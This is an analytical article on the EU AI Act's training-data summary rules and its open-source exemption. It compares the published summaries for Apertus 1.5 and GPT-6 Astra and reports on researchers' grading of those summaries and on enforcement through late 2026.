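Developers choose one of three bands to report the total size of each type of data. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would be in the same band as a dataset a thousandth of the size. Developers don't have to disclose the mixture. A company with preference data like Llama 2's could describe all 1.4 million comparisons in a sentence or two, which is much less detail than Meta volunteered in 2023.

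The rule about domain names applies only to pages that the developer, or someone working for it, crawled. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so developers that use it have to name it and explain in general terms how they chose pages from it. If two companies trained on the same newspaper's articles, one using Common Crawl and the other its own crawler, only the second might have to name the newspaper's website.

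The Commission defends this level of detail as a balance between protecting trade secrets and serving people such as copyright owners, who need information to enforce their rights. It cites a recital (an introductory paragraph explaining the law's aims) that describes the summary as "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". Listing every work would go beyond what the Act requires. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office will not check whether a model was trained on a particular work.

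### The exemption for open source models

Developers of open source models don't have to prepare documentation for the authorities or for downstream developers, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. Developers who qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content.

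The Act's open-source exemption does not require providers to release their training data or training code. The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter because it requires the code.

Many open-weight models probably don't qualify for the exemption because of their licences. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence grants all the necessary freedoms, but the licences for Kimi K3 and FLUX.2 dev don't. Under Recital 103, a component also loses the exemption if its developer sells it or otherwise makes money from it, for example through paid support, though putting it on an open repository doesn't count as making money. It is less clear whether a model keeps the exemption if its developer gives away the weights but also sells access to the model on its own servers.

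The legislators seem to have been unsure how much an open release reveals. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* reproduces their view that a free licence, with public weights and information on architecture and use, ensures "high levels of transparency and openness". But they concede in the European Commission's *Recital 104* that such a release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set", which is why they kept the summary and the copyright policy compulsory.

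There is a good practical case for leaving the data out of the conditions. A stricter rule would exclude nearly every capable model, as it would in the Open Source Initiative's definition, and under the Act it would also remove one incentive to publish weights. Small teams would lose most because they are least able to pay for the extra paperwork. Developers must still publish the summary, whatever the licence.

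Open Future, a European non-profit, took the opposite view in *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards*. It pointed out that the EU was the first legislature to settle on a definition of open source AI, and expected this to influence other countries. If so, developers elsewhere may also learn that they can keep their data secret and still get the legal benefits of being open.

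A more specific flaw in the exemption is that an open developer with secret training data has to give the AI Office less information about that data than a closed competitor does. The two annexes cover the origin and selection of the training data, which nobody can determine from the weights. The exemption does make sense for the architecture, which they also cover, because a regulator who can download a model doesn't need a document listing its layers. The legislators could have kept the data entries compulsory for open models with private datasets. Developers would not have had to publish anything, since the AI Office must keep the documents confidential.

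Models with systemic risk get no exemption. Recital 104 says only that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse them. The likely reasoning is that publishing weights lets other people test a model but doesn't oblige anyone to do so, and nobody can recall the weights if a serious problem appears later. The duty to protect a model from theft has little point once anyone can download it, but the other duties matter at least as much as they do for a closed model.

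Some strong open models stay under the computing threshold. By the same rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a third of the threshold. The figure is low because the model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. The Commission itself would have to designate such a model to remove the exemption.

### Two summaries: Apertus 1.5 and GPT-6 Astra

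Apertus is a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Its developers released version 1.5 in October 2026. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers started from the two Apertus 1.0 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. They trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion, adding images and audio.

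The team published the weights from each main stage, intermediate checkpoints, and the code for preparing data, training and testing. It used only datasets that anyone can download, and published a list of them with their versions and licences. Recording the version helps because a dataset's contents can change while its name stays the same, as happened with LAION's links. The team also applied websites' opt-outs retroactively to pages crawled earlier.

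For post-training, the release includes the fine-tuning mixture, the preference pairs, the larger pool of rated answers the pairs came from, and a charter of the principles that the models should follow. Outsiders can therefore compare the developer's stated values with the preference data, which Lambert found they usually cannot do.

In the release inventory, Apertus 1.5's data and code would be "released" and its weights "released with conditions". The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, but people must accept a usage policy before downloading them. The model probably qualifies for the open source exemption, unless the AI Office objects to the usage policy. Training the larger model took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. If Apertus 1.5 does qualify, the law requires only the training-data summary and a copyright policy, and the team published almost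 everything else by choice.

OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra only as a service. The company filled in the same template for its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is dated the day before the model went on sale in the EU.

| What a reader might ask | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How much data? | 15 trillion tokens, then about 4 trillion or 2 trillion more | The top band for text, images, audio and video |
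| Which public datasets? | All of them, with versions and licences | Common Crawl, without a version |
| Which websites? | Readers can search the datasets | Kinds of site, but no names |
| Which private datasets? | None | Data from unnamed partners |
| Which examples and judgements in post-training? | Published files | A short description of work by OpenAI, its vendors and professionals |

OpenAI's summary confirms that the company may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of its training data. It also names the company's crawler, GPTBot, so website owners know which one to block.

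Other answers are hard to interpret. OpenAI answered a yes-or-no question about whether it had licensed data from copyright owners by ticking "Other", a box that isn't on the Commission's form. It answered "no" when asked whether it had used people's interactions with GPT-6 Astra, and "yes" for its other products. Both answers can be true, since the public had not used the model before its release, but a reader who saw only the "no" could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used ChatGPT conversations.

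OpenAI also reports that its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so someone else presumably collected the earliest pages, and the summary doesn't identify who did.

OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but names only Common Crawl, a text dataset. A developer must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the total for its type. OpenAI could therefore correctly name no image datasets only if it had used at least 34, because with 33 or fewer the largest must exceed 3%. The same goes for audio and video. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI used that many, though it may well have.

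The missing domain names look like a clearer breach. The template requires a list of site names and gives "example.com" as a model entry, but OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources". The company could point out that the Commission's notice describes this part as a summary in "narrative form".

The novelist can download the Apertus datasets and search them for her work. For GPT-6 Astra, she can check whether Common Crawl ever copied her website, but not whether OpenAI used that version of the crawl or kept her pages after filtering. Filters can remove most of a crawl, as Ai2's did, so finding her site in Common Crawl would be only weak evidence that the model was trained on it.

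### Grading the summaries

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla have developed a way to score these documents (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* breaks the template into 242 checks, scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives more weight to the more important ones. Each document then gets one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and one for usefulness (whether people can find it and act on it).

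*GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker from the AI Accountability Lab, gives Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Meta's Muse Spark gets a C and a D+. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family, much of whose data is public, gets a B and a C+.

These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. The summary for Bria 3.2 describes a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little more than ticked boxes. The summary scored 94.74% for usefulness, close to the 97.14% for Apertus 1.0, although a reader could know far more about what went into Apertus.

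The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than training data. Batlle-Roca and colleagues describe it as 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its effects after release. They also repeat a criticism that outsiders cannot examine or dispute its individual ratings. The Lab's tracker is narrower, but it links to each summary and publishes notes on the grades, so a developer can see where it lost marks and dispute the grade.

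### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the AI Office could not enforce them, and most large companies published very little. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised both companies for giving only brief descriptions of their training data in the documents released with the models.

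By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Apertus team, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a similar document that Microsoft had published for its Phi-4 model, giving it a D and an F. Where the form called for information about public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

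The AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus on AI had amended parts of the Act by then, but the official text of 27 July shows no changes to Article 53.

The deadline clearly prompted developers to publish summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and its tracker listed 80 by 2 December, including several from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The tracker also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, though the Lab calls this analysis preliminary.

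The additional summaries provided little more information. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl had not given the version. Some documents were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. They also objected to phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether a company took a precaution for that model.

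By August, the Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The summary for DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Kimi K3 is not listed among the summaries found or those missing.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta and DeepSeek therefore have more time for Llama 2 and R1, and they may explain any gaps where they can no longer find the information. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so it does not qualify for the extension, and the Lab lists it among the models with missing summaries.

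The Lab's tracker, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether developers' summaries comply, and mentions no fines so far. The missing website names would be a sensible place to start, because the AI Office can check the published summaries for these names without inspecting anyone's training data.
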